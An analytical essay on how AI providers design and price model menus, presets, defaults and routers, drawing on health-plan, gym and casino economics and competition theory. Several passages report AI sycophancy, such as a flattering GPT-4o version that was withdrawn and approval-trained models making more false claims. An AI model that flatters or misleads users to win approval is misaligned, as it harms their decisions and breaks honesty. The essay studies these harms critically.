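When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed GPT-4o, which angered some GPT-4o users. By August 12 it had restored GPT-4o for everyone on a paid plan. OpenAI (2026) later said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. On August 15 OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

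OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Of the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people. Because newer models were the default, these users had deliberately selected GPT-4o, whereas many of the others may have just kept the default.

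It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o served its remaining users well. A novelist may have found that it suggested better plots, and so lost a useful tool when OpenAI retired it. Another user may have returned each day for praise, and may be better off without the model. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for excessive flattery, and experiments suggest that people can like a sycophantic system that slightly harms them. We can't tell these two users apart from usage figures, because both would have chosen GPT-4o every day.

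### Presets that spread

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025 it added or renamed several presets, including Friendly, Candid and Professional, and in December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting. These style options are the closest ChatGPT's menu comes to purely horizontal variants.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. This is a share of responses, not of people, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

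The same article shows that a preset can affect people who never select it. While training the model for the Nerdy preset, OpenAI accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy responses came to contain two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, with about 78 times as many per response as other responses. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't instructed to be nerdy.

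OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026 and moved its users to the default personality. Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless, but flattery could spread in the same way. Training an agreeable preset for users who wanted one might also make the provider's default more flattering. Comparing the two would then understate how much the preset had changed the default.

### From model names to amounts of thinking

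In March 2026 OpenAI reduced the main options for paying users to Instant, Thinking and Pro. On June 10 it redesigned the picker again, mostly around the amount of reasoning. Plus subscribers could choose Instant, Medium or High, while Pro subscribers also had Extra High and two Pro settings. Medium, High and Extra High were new names for existing levels of thinking, and OpenAI removed the lightest level. Users could let Instant switch to Medium automatically.

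Users of the new picker can choose without knowing how o3 differs from GPT-4.1, but they have to judge whether a question is worth a longer wait, which can be hard before seeing an answer. OpenAI gave no usage figures when it announced the redesign, so it is unclear whether people now choose differently.

The variant behind a label can also change. When OpenAI shortened Standard thinking time on January 10, it accidentally shortened Extended too. People who had chosen more reasoning got less than before until OpenAI restored Extended on February 4. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that thinking times are not directly comparable between models, because the company tunes each one separately. Someone who has learned which setting suits them may therefore have to learn again after an update.

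### Why developers may choose better

Developers who build apps on AI models can compare prices on OpenRouter and switch models with little technical work. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* found that new models there gained users rapidly and then levelled off within weeks, and that apps commonly used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of firms used more than one model, but most concentrated their use on one. They interpret this as experimentation, so many firms may try several models and then settle on a favourite.

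Developers can also test models on far more examples than consumers can. Suppose one model answers 85% of questions correctly and another 80%, and their mistakes are independent. A developer who gives each model 1,000 questions with known answers will almost always find that the first does better. If a consumer tries ten questions on each, the better model will lead only half the time, the two will tie 23% of the time, and the worse one will lead 27% of the time. Even these figures assume that the consumer can recognise a correct answer.

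Developers often choose a model even when a cheaper one has the same test score. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet supplied less than 30% of tokens. Developers may value reliability or other qualities that the scores don't measure, or they may be slow to leave a familiar supplier.

A developer who chooses well may still not choose what is best for the app's users. The maker of a companionship app could test which model keeps people talking longest and pick one that flatters them.

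### When a default changes the outcome

Consumers who don't test models often keep whatever setting they start with. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, work out when such a default affects how much reasoning a user gets. In their model, a provider sets a price per token, p, and a default number of reasoning tokens, r₀. The user can keep the default, choose another number or leave. With r reasoning tokens, the chance of a correct answer is

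Q(r) = D + A(1 − e^(−br))

Here D is the accuracy without reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add, and b measures how quickly the gains run out. The user's net benefit is

u(r) = vQ(r) − p(T + r) − s(t + cr)

A correct answer is worth v to the user, who loses s for each second of waiting. T is the number of tokens billed for the question and the final answer, t is the waiting time without reasoning, and c is the extra time per reasoning token.

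A user who customises adds tokens until another one would be worth no more than its price and the extra wait. This gives

r* = (1/b) · ln(vAb/(p + sc))

or zero if even the first token isn't worthwhile. Someone who keeps the default gets an additional benefit, δ, from avoiding the effort of changing it. They therefore keep it if

u(r₀) + δ ≥ u(r*)

and if u(r₀) + δ is at least zero, since otherwise they would leave.

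If δ is zero, the user accepts only a default equal to r* and corrects any other, so the default doesn't affect the outcome. If δ is positive, the user will usually accept a range of defaults, and the provider can choose the one it likes best. A provider that profits from each extra token sets the largest acceptable default, and one that loses enough on each token sets the smallest. Between these cases, the provider may choose a default in the middle, because accurate answers help keep customers.

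Gundogan and colleagues fitted the accuracy curve to the results of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. In their example, a correct answer is worth 250 to the user, a second of waiting costs 5, and keeping the default is worth 5, all in the same unit of money. The provider's best price is about 0.0125 per token. The table compares this case with a subscription that charges nothing per token, using the same values.

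| | Payment per token | Flat subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens the user would choose | 1,800 | 13,500 |
| Provider's default | 4,200 | 9,400 |
| Accuracy with the user's choice | 13% | 58% |
| Accuracy with the default | 28% | 48% |

The user who pays per token gets more reasoning than they would choose, and the subscriber gets less. The first user's answers are more accurate, but the improvement is worth less to them than the extra tokens and waiting time. Both users lose about 5 compared with their own choice. Avoiding the effort of changing the setting is worth the same amount to them, so neither changes it.

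With a real chatbot, the effort per question may be tiny. ChatGPT remembers a user's preferred thinking time, so if changing it takes 50 cents' worth of effort and the new setting lasts for 500 questions, δ is a tenth of a cent per question. Effort matters more to people who want extra reasoning only occasionally, since they have to change the setting each time. In June 2026, OpenAI reduced that effort by letting paying users hold down the send button on their phones to choose a model for a single message.

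Gundogan and colleagues' result also depends on users knowing how accurate the model would be at every setting. Someone who doesn't know how much longer reasoning would help may keep a default that leaves them worse off by far more than δ. For such a user, the default can matter even if changing it takes no effort. So when people keep a default, it is risky to infer that it suits them or that they value convenience.

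### Whose interest does a router serve?

A router is in effect a default that changes with each question. A good one could serve people better than any fixed setting, because they wouldn't have to judge which questions are hard. But a provider that charges a flat fee or nothing has a reason to skimp on computing, so its router may use reasoning less often than users would want, unless better answers bring in enough revenue to cover the extra computing.

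GPT-5's router doesn't seem to be purely for saving money. If Altman's figures are right, the share of free users who got reasoning on a given day rose at least sevenfold, at OpenAI's expense. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that the router was the first step in OpenAI's plan to make money from free users. A router could, for example, give a better model to someone choosing a washing machine than to someone doing homework, because the first conversation might lead to a sale.

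On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching free and Go users to reasoning automatically, and gave them the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said this would "maximize choice", while Gizmodo's headline was *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Free users again had to select reasoning themselves, as they had before GPT-5, when fewer than 1% of them used it on a given day.

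OpenAI's motive for shortening the default thinking time is hard to identify because impatient users and a provider trying to save money would both favour the change. A better test would be whether OpenAI also shortened the default for developers who pay by the token. Doing so would usually reduce its revenue, so saving money on computing would be a weaker explanation.

To protect users, routers can also override their choice of model. In October 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations showing signs of acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant, even when the user had selected a different non-reasoning model. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for comfort could get another model when they were most upset. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Without that information, users couldn't tell whether the model they had selected or its replacement had helped them.

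A company that runs an independent router has less reason to save on another company's computing, but its router may still choose badly. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tested routers including OpenRouter's, which sorts each prompt by type of task. According to the paper, it then picks whichever models people used most for that type of task in the previous seven days. This lets a newcomer benefit from other developers' testing. But popularity also reflects price and what most people need, so someone translating a contract may get a model that became popular for translating product reviews.

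## What does a seller do when it knows that users choose badly?

A provider that sees millions of conversations may know better than its users which variant suits them. If they choose badly, it can help them choose better, or it can design and price its menu to profit from their mistakes. It is hard to measure how much users lose by choosing the wrong variant, but economists have measured how much people lose by choosing the wrong health plan or gym membership.

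### Overpaying for insurance and gyms

Suppose one health plan costs $600 a year more than another, and its deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes, is $500 lower. If the plans are otherwise identical, the first is worse for everyone, because the lower deductible saves a patient at most $500. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American company whose menu contained many plans like the first. Most employees picked one, and their excess spending came to 24% of their premiums. Most of them did not switch to a better plan the following year.

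Employers may offer such plans without meaning to exploit anyone. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, looked at firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was the better deal across a wide range of medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year. Liu and Sydnor suggest that employers simply pass on to employees the difference in average cost between the two plans. If sicker employees prefer the low deductible, that difference can be far larger than the extra cover is worth.

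The value of a gym membership depends on how often the member goes. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) matched the contracts of 7,752 members of three New England clubs with a record of every visit. At two of the clubs, members could buy ten visits for $100, pay $70 to $85 a month until they cancelled, or pay for a year at a discount. Members who chose the monthly contract without an employer's subsidy paid over $17 a visit in their first six months, and 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, they spent an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than they would have spent paying per visit.

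Overconfidence explains both why members chose the flat fee and why they let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187. They may have chosen the fee on purpose, because it makes each extra visit free and so encourages them to go, but that doesn't explain the delay. In a separate survey at a shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members of the three clubs went about 4.2 times. When the researchers told people to assume five visits a month, 30 out of 48 preferred the ten-visit pass.

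Whether experience helped depended on the contract. The annual contract expired, so members had to decide whether to sign up again. Infrequent visitors tended to drop out, and the average price per visit fell from $15.22 in the first year to $11.32 in the second. The monthly contract renewed automatically, and the price per visit rose from $17.27 in the first six months to $22.56 in the next six. Monthly members paid extra for the option to cancel, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year.

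### Sorting customers by their mistakes

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, work out what a monopolist should sell to customers who misjudge their own future behaviour. A customer signs a contract now and decides how much to use later, when their tastes will have changed. The seller knows about the change, but the customer thinks there is a probability θ that it won't happen. A customer with a θ of 0 is fully sophisticated, and one with a θ of 1 is fully naive. The customer values a contract at

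θ[u(a) − t(a)] + (1 − θ)[u(b) − t(b)]

*u* measures value by the customer's present tastes, and *t* is the payment. The customer would choose *a* if their tastes stayed the same, but will choose *b* once their tastes change. Eliaz and Spiegler call *a* the imaginary action and *b* the real one, because only *b* happens.

In their example, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay $6 to do so. After one game, they will pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers a standard price of $6 a game and a promotion with the first game free and ten more for $49.99. A naive visitor takes the promotion, expecting to play only the free game, but then pays $49.99 for the other ten. A sophisticated visitor chooses the standard price because they know $6 is too much to tempt them into a second game. If visitors place no value on the extra games before they start playing, only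 those at least 88% sure of stopping after one game would expect to gain from the promotion.

In ordinary screening, the cheap option tempts people who would pay more. The standard price does not tempt the casino's naive customers, because they think the promotion is a gift. The casino therefore has no reason to degrade the option meant for sophisticated customers or to turn those customers away. It makes its largest profit from the most naive customers, who get the contract that harms them.

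People who seem to choose badly may be sophisticated about their own weaknesses. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a menu of two credit cards, one of which charges less for every amount borrowed. Customers who know they will be tempted to overspend choose the other card, because its high rate on large debts will stop them.

Exploitation in this theory depends on the customer's mistaken belief. If θ were the true probability and the seller agreed with it, the seller would offer everyone the same contract, and it would not exploit them. If customers' tastes were stable but they still misjudged what they would want, exploitation could continue, but sorting customers might no longer be free, and the seller might turn some away. *Consumer optimism and price discrimination* (2008), by the same economists, studies customers who put too much weight on cases where the product would be very valuable to them.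 The monopolist designs its menu to sort them by how optimistic they are. Someone who overrates an AI variant is in a similar position to these customers.

### A frank variant and a flattering one

Suppose a provider sells two variants that cost nothing to run. Half of its users know what each variant is worth to them per month. The other half overrate flattery and underrate frankness.

| | True value, as informed users see it | Value as mistaken users see it | Price |
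|---|---|---|---|
| Frank variant | $60 | $50 | $60 |
| Flattering variant | $40 | $65 | $65 |

Informed users buy the frank variant and break even. Mistaken users buy the flattering one and think they break even, but each pays $65 for something worth $40 and so loses $25. Neither group wants the other's variant, so the provider pays no information rent. The most harmful variant is also the most expensive, whereas a damaged good has to be cheaper than the full version.

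The provider would sell the flattering variant even if it had no informed users, because mistaken users will pay more for it. It therefore isn't making that variant worse to protect its sales of the frank one. Suppose extra flattery raised what mistaken users think the variant is worth to $70 and cut its true value to $30. The provider could then charge $70, and each mistaken user would lose $40. The provider would earn nothing from an improvement that mistaken users didn't notice.

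If the provider sold only the frank variant, its most profitable price would be $50, and every user would gain $10. Adding the flattering variant and raising the frank one's price to $60 earns the provider an average of $12.50 more per user. But informed users' gain falls from $10 to zero, and mistaken users go from gaining $10 to losing $25. Across both groups, users are $22.50 worse off on average.

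### When users find out

The provider's calculation changes if mistaken users learn what the frank variant is worth. Suppose they realise after a month of using it that it is worth $60. A provider that sold only this variant could then charge everyone $50 for the first month and $60 afterwards. The table compares the two strategies over a year, for one informed user and one mistaken user combined.

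| What mistaken users do with the flattering variant | Revenue from both variants | Revenue from the frank variant alone | Mistaken user's loss when both are on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn after a month, then buy the frank one | $1,445 | $1,420 | $25 |
| Learn after a month, then leave | $785 | $1,420 | $25 |
| Learn after 6 months, then leave | $1,110 | $1,420 | $150 |
| Learn after 11 months, then leave | $1,435 | $1,420 | $275 |
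| Never learn about either variant | $1,500 | $1,200 | $300 |

If users who discover their mistake switch variants, the provider still gains slightly from having misled them. It loses that advantage if more than about 4% of them leave the provider instead. If they all leave, selling the flattering variant is profitable only if they stay mistaken for nearly as long as they would have kept using the frank one. Users may also stay after they learn the truth, like the gym members who kept paying for months after their last visit.

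People may learn faster when they lose more from a mistake. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026), customers can spend time and effort to discover their mistakes, and they do so if the loss they would avoid outweighs that time and effort. A seller that takes more from each naive customer will therefore have fewer of them.

Suppose the cost of checking varies evenly among the mistaken users from nothing to $25 a month. If the flattering variant is priced at $65, being mistaken costs $25, so all of these users check and then buy the frank variant. The provider earns the most by cutting the price to $62.50. Being mistaken then costs $22.50, so 10% of these users don't check, and the provider earns $2.50 more from each of them than from a user of the frank variant. The possibility of checking therefore slightly protects even users who never check, because it lowers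 the price they pay.

This assumes that people know what a mistake costs them even if they haven't noticed it. Balzer and Young suggest that people may have a general sense that they could be wrong, or that the model summarises a longer process of learning from experience and advice. They cite some evidence that costly mistakes attract more attention. Allcott and colleagues (2022) found that only the least experienced quarter of payday borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. But Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found that people regularly fail to cancel subscriptions they no longer value, and argued that each charge is too small to be worth monitoring. A $20-a-month AI plan is more like those subscriptions than a payday loan.

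### Does the argument fit AI?

AI users may ask hundreds of questions a month, so they get far more practice than people choosing a health plan. Some also find out whether the answers were right. A programmer whose code fails its tests will not keep paying extra for a model that praised the code. Public complaints can alert people who hadn't noticed a problem, and OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

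So far, companies don't seem to be supplying ever more flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 54 other models from eight companies on the opening messages from its experiment. On average, they were about as sycophantic as the experiment's ordinary chatbot and much less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one. Newer models showed no clear trend towards more flattery. People who used AI at least weekly were no easier to mislead than less frequent users, and talking to a chatbot moved them further from their initial leanings. They may have learned to discount flattery, though frequent users could differ in other ways too.

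These findings are evidence against the idea that a flattering variant sells at a premium today, but they are weaker evidence about mistakes that users can't see. The experiment measured decisions made within minutes, and the harm from flattery may take much longer to appear. If a chatbot praises a business plan that fails a year later, the business owner can blame the economy. In another experiment, which lasted three weeks, users became less satisfied with other people, but the change was too small for most users to trace to a chatbot.

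Flattery can also make users less likely to look for mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews work by Rathje and colleagues in which people who talked to sycophantic models became more certain of their views and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. A gym member who stays at home can notice that they are paying for exercise they don't get. But when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, the agreement feels like confirmation, so each further conversation may make the user more confident in the mistake instead of helping them learn from it.

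*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds this effect into a model of how often people use an AI whose picture of their values has gone out of date. The probability that they use it is

P = exp(−γ(1 − s)d²)

where d is the distance between the user's values and the AI's picture of them, γ is how strongly users react to a bad fit, and s is sycophancy, from 0 to almost 1. If γ and d are both 1, an AI with no sycophancy gets used 37% of the time. With s at 0.9, the figure is 90%, although the AI fits the user no better. The model assumes that flattery hides the misfit, so it can't tell us how often this happens.

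The pricing argument is therefore weak for code, translation and arithmetic, where users soon notice errors. It is stronger for advice about relationships, health habits or creative work, where users may not notice for months that a pleasant answer is wrong. Even there, a provider would need to find people willing to pay extra for flattery, and the experiments described earlier didn't test whether such people exist. A provider might instead use flattery to keep people subscribed or to show them more ads, and the harmful variant could then be cheap or free.

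### Which remedy fits which mistake?

Disclosure helps people who are wrong about what a variant does. In the example, mistaken users who learned and accepted the true values would buy the frank variant. But general information may not be enough, because, as Eliaz and Spiegler point out, overconfident customers may believe the seller about everyone else but not about themselves. A gym member who hears that most people go once a week can still expect to go three times. The member's own attendance record would be harder to dismiss. Similarly, an AI provider could tell subscribers how often they have used the features they pay for.

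Economists disagree about how disclosure affects the people it doesn't reach. Inderst and Peitz (2012), in *Informing Consumers about their own Preferences*, consider a monopolist with some customers who don't know enough about their future demand. When more customers become informed, those who remain uninformed benefit too, because the firm has less to gain from distorting its offers to them. In Balzer and Young's model, those who remain uninformed can be worse off. Suppose a campaign made checking free for every mistaken user whose cost of checking had been below $24. Only 4% would remain mistaken, but they would be the people least likely to check, so the provider's best price for the flattering variant would rise from $62.50 to $64. A campaign should therefore try to reach the people who find checking hardest, not only those who were about to discover the mistake themselves.

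A trial period helps users correct mistakes that show up quickly. A user who expects the frank variant to be unpleasant may find after a month that it is worth $60. The same trial could mislead someone about the flattering variant, because they would enjoy the praise before any harm appeared. Users could compare the variants more fairly in a trial of several weeks that recorded results, such as how their drafts fared with an editor, than in a few pleasant conversations.

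Free trials can also exploit mistakes. Eliaz and Spiegler mention credit card companies that send customers a cheque for trying a card protection plan. Customers can keep the cheque if they cancel in time, and naive customers accept because they expect to cancel, but then don't. The gym records suggest a simple safeguard, which is to end the trial unless the user renews it. A reminder before automatic renewal is milder, but it may make users less careful at the start. This happens in Balzer and Young's model when people expect help later, and the seller often responds by exploiting those who remain naive more heavily.

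Choosing a variant in advance can help people who know which one serves them but give in to another in the moment. Someone might want criticism of their business decisions but switch to the flattering variant after a bad day. They could choose the frank variant for all financial questions and ask for a 24-hour delay before any change takes effect. Like the casino's standard price, this helps only people who foresee the temptation, because naive users would see no need for it. Some who sign up may not understand what they are agreeing to, since gym members have accepted both contracts that reward more visits and contracts that reward fewer.

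If a user believes that the flattering variant gives better advice, choosing in advance would make matters worse by locking in the mistake. Such a user needs accurate information, then a trial long enough to test it, before committing to a variant.

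## Does competition between providers protect users?

A provider can profit from a degraded or flattering variant only while its users have no better alternative. A rival might offer one, but rivals have their own interests, so a user who leaves one biased provider may end up with another.

### When biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by Natalie Collina and colleagues, works out when a user can do well even though every provider is biased. In one example, a doctor consults AI models built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

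Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from taking action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) provider i's payoff from the same action. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ, adding up to one, and a constant c such that for every action and every set of facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In other words, some weighted average of the providers' interests comes within ε of the user's interests, apart from a constant.

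Suppose each of two drug companies gains a bonus b when the doctor prescribes its drug. Exactly one company gets the bonus whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average bonus is always b/2. Subtracting that constant from the companies' average payoff leaves only the patient's health, which is all the doctor cares about, so ε is zero.

A bias that all providers share doesn't cancel out. If the doctor could also prescribe a cheap generic that neither company makes, the average bonus would be b/2 for the branded drugs and zero for the generic. With equal weights, ε would then be at least b/4.

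### What competition guarantees

In the model, providers commit to how their AI systems will respond, and the user then learns how each system behaves. The theorems describe Nash equilibria, in which no provider could gain by changing only its own system. They compare the user's payoff with what the user would get from a single, perfectly aligned provider.

Collina and colleagues prove three results. First, if the user consults every provider, and a perfectly aligned provider could lead them to the best action, their payoff in any equilibrium is within 2ε of what the aligned provider would give. Second, a user who sometimes picks a worse action still comes close to the best possible payoff, provided the user reports their beliefs honestly, conversations are long enough, and the user's information partly substitutes for the providers'. The third result is the closest to choosing from a menu.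 A user who evaluates every system and uses only the one with the highest expected benefit also gets within 2ε of the aligned provider's payoff, and this result needs no assumption about who knows what.

The proof of the last result is short. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user did worse than this. Any provider could then win the user by behaving exactly as a perfectly aligned provider would. Since this is an equilibrium, no provider wants to do so, which means that for every i

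Uᵢ(aligned) ≤ Uᵢ(now)

Averaging these inequalities with the weights wᵢ turns the providers' payoffs into the user's, with an error of at most ε on each side:

u(aligned) ≤ u(now) + 2ε

This contradicts the assumption that the user was doing worse.

In the drug company example, if the doctor's model favours one company's drug, the other company gains by offering an honest model. Suppose each drug is right for half of the patients, and the doctor uses company A's model, which recommends A's drug to everyone. If company B offered an honest model, the doctor would switch to it, more patients would recover, and B's share of prescriptions would rise from zero to half.

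These providers care about what the user does, not about being chosen. A fixed fee for winning the user would strengthen the argument, because the provider that became honest would collect it. But the model leaves out prices and running costs, so it can't show whether competition would stop a provider from using less computing power than its subscribers want.

### Several variants from one provider

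If company A owned both models, it would have no reason to make either one honest, because an honest model would lose it prescriptions and win none from a rival. In the theory, a company therefore counts as one provider however many variants it sells, since they all serve the same interests. The condition then requires the company's interests to match the user's.

The same difference matters for degraded variants. A provider may keep its cheap variant poor because a better one would take sales from its expensive variant. A rival wouldn't lose those sales, so it doesn't have that reason to avoid offering a better cheap variant.

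An appendix to the paper shows that even advisers with opposite interests may not help if they ignore each other. A judge has to convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 point for a wrong verdict. A prosecutor gets the same points as the judge after a conviction and none after an acquittal, and a defence lawyer gets the reverse. Their points always add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel exactly.

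Now suppose each side advises the judge as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant reported as innocent then has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge, who acquits when the case is evenly balanced, lets them go. The judge averages 5/3 points, the same as by convicting everyone without advice. If the two sides responded to each other, the judge would average 2 points in every equilibrium.

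So a user who compares answers from one provider's candid and agreeable variants may learn less than one who compares answers from rival providers. In the paper's simulations of markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider significantly raised the user's payoff in the worst equilibrium in most cases.

### Do real biases cancel?

Collina and colleagues also measured how closely a mixture of imperfect models can match a person. In the experiment with rephrased prompts, 100 AI personas judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of their scores had about 52% less squared error than the best single persona. In a similar test on films, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was about 71%. An unweighted average of the film personas did worse than the best single one.

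The researchers also compared nine language models with people's answers to opinion polls on subjects such as gender, race and climate. In samples of 50 people per survey, the best combination of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model.

No menu offers these mixtures, so a user who picks one of the 100 personas can do no better than the best single persona. With rival providers, nobody would have to build the mixture, because the proof only requires that it exist. However, the experiments measure average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. They also use models' answers as a proxy for companies' interests, which may be quite different.

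If every provider tries to serve the user's interests and errs at random, the errors tend to cancel as the number of providers grows. Under the paper's formula, 415 providers are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1 when there are ten possible actions and ten possible sets of facts. Fewer might be enough, since the formula covers the worst case, but the newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models.

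Errors also have to be independent, and some clearly aren't. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, every model tested, across eight companies, gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. If the companies' interests share that bias, no weighted average of those interests will remove it.

### When users have different interests

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up by four of the same researchers, considers many users at once. If providers can give each user a personal system, a fairly weak condition protects every user. Each provider's payoff must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's interests must be close to a weighted combination of the different providers' parts for that user. A provider can win over a badly served user without changing what anyone else gets, so the earlier proof applies to each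 user separately.

This protection is limited because the benchmark includes only information that the competing providers have in common. A company with years of someone's chats might be able to serve them much better than its rivals could, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Personal systems are also unsafe without competition. The paper cites earlier work in which a lone provider that can tailor what it reveals exploits each user individually.

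A single public system can fail every user under the same weak condition. Suppose firms A and B can each either try to pick the right option out of 100 or opt out. Picking the right option is worth 1 to a firm and opting out is worth 0.05, so a firm with no information opts out. One provider gets 1/3 if A picks the right option and 2/3 if B opts out. The other provider's payoffs are the same with A and B swapped. If either provider's public system revealed the answer, both firms would use it and each provider would get only 1/3. If neither system reveals it, both firms opt out and each provider gets 2/3. So neither provider reveals the answer, and each firm gets 0.05 instead of 1.

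A menu open to everyone wouldn't solve this problem. If a provider added an informative variant for firm A, firm B would choose it too, because the two firms want exactly the same variant. The provider therefore can't satisfy the incentive constraint needed to keep them on different variants.

A menu does work under the stronger condition that each provider's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the users' payoffs. No provider then gains from a user's ignorance. In the proof, a provider begins each conversation by asking what type of user it is talking to, then continues in the way that best suits that type. Users have no reason to lie, because the conversation meant for their type is also the best one for them. These conversations form a menu of variants without prices. The guarantee is weaker than with personal systems because the question uses up a round of conversation and the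 possible loss is larger when the provider also cares about many other users.

A new customer can also make a public system worse for existing customers. In one of the paper's examples, a provider serves its only user perfectly until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. The provider then tells both users nothing, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

When researchers compared nine language models' poll answers with those of demographic groups, errors were about 30% to 40% larger under the stronger condition. Among political groups, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest to match.

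### If users misjudge the providers

All these guarantees assume that providers don't change how a system behaves after users have evaluated it. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are expensive to train and stay fixed once a company releases it. But subscribers buy access to a service, and the models behind it can change. OpenAI has changed the models and thinking times behind ChatGPT's labels several times. A provider could attract users with a frank system and later make it more flattering.

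The proof also requires users to recognise the better provider and switch to it. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people choosing between AI agents did little better than chance. If users can't tell which system would serve them best, a provider gains nothing by offering it.

Suppose again that a frank variant is worth $60 a month and a flattering one $40, but mistaken users value them at $50 and $65. A monopolist charged these users $65 for the flattering variant, so each lost $25. If many rivals could supply both variants at no cost, prices would fall to zero and each mistaken user would gain $40. But they would still choose the flattering variant and miss the extra $20 they would get from the frank one.

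Competition could then make the flattering variant worse. If more flattery raised its perceived value to $70 and cut its true value to $30, the first provider to add it could charge nearly $5 until rivals copied the change. After that, mistaken users would be $30 ahead instead of $40.

### What training for approval does

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether AI models become less honest when they learn to win over an audience. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message and said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the models to write more like the winning versions and to predict the audience's comments. The table compares the trained models with the originals.

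| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The trained models gained popularity with simulated people, and human participants also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

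But dishonesty can't explain most of the gain in sales. The trained Llama's win rate was about six percentage points above an even split, while the share of its pitches containing false claims rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A company that removed those claims might keep nearly all of the advantage. The audiences were also judging attempts to persuade them, and people may judge an assistant's answers to their own questions differently.

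Evidence from conversations with chatbots is more encouraging. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, and they slightly disliked extra sycophancy. Providers can therefore compete for users without making chatbots more sycophantic. But chatbots may already be more sycophantic than is good for users.

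### Open-weight models as an alternative

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, or pay one of several companies to run it. A provider that degrades its cheap variant too far will lose informed users to these models, so the quality of the best ones limits how much it can degrade the variant without losing those users.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. But public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

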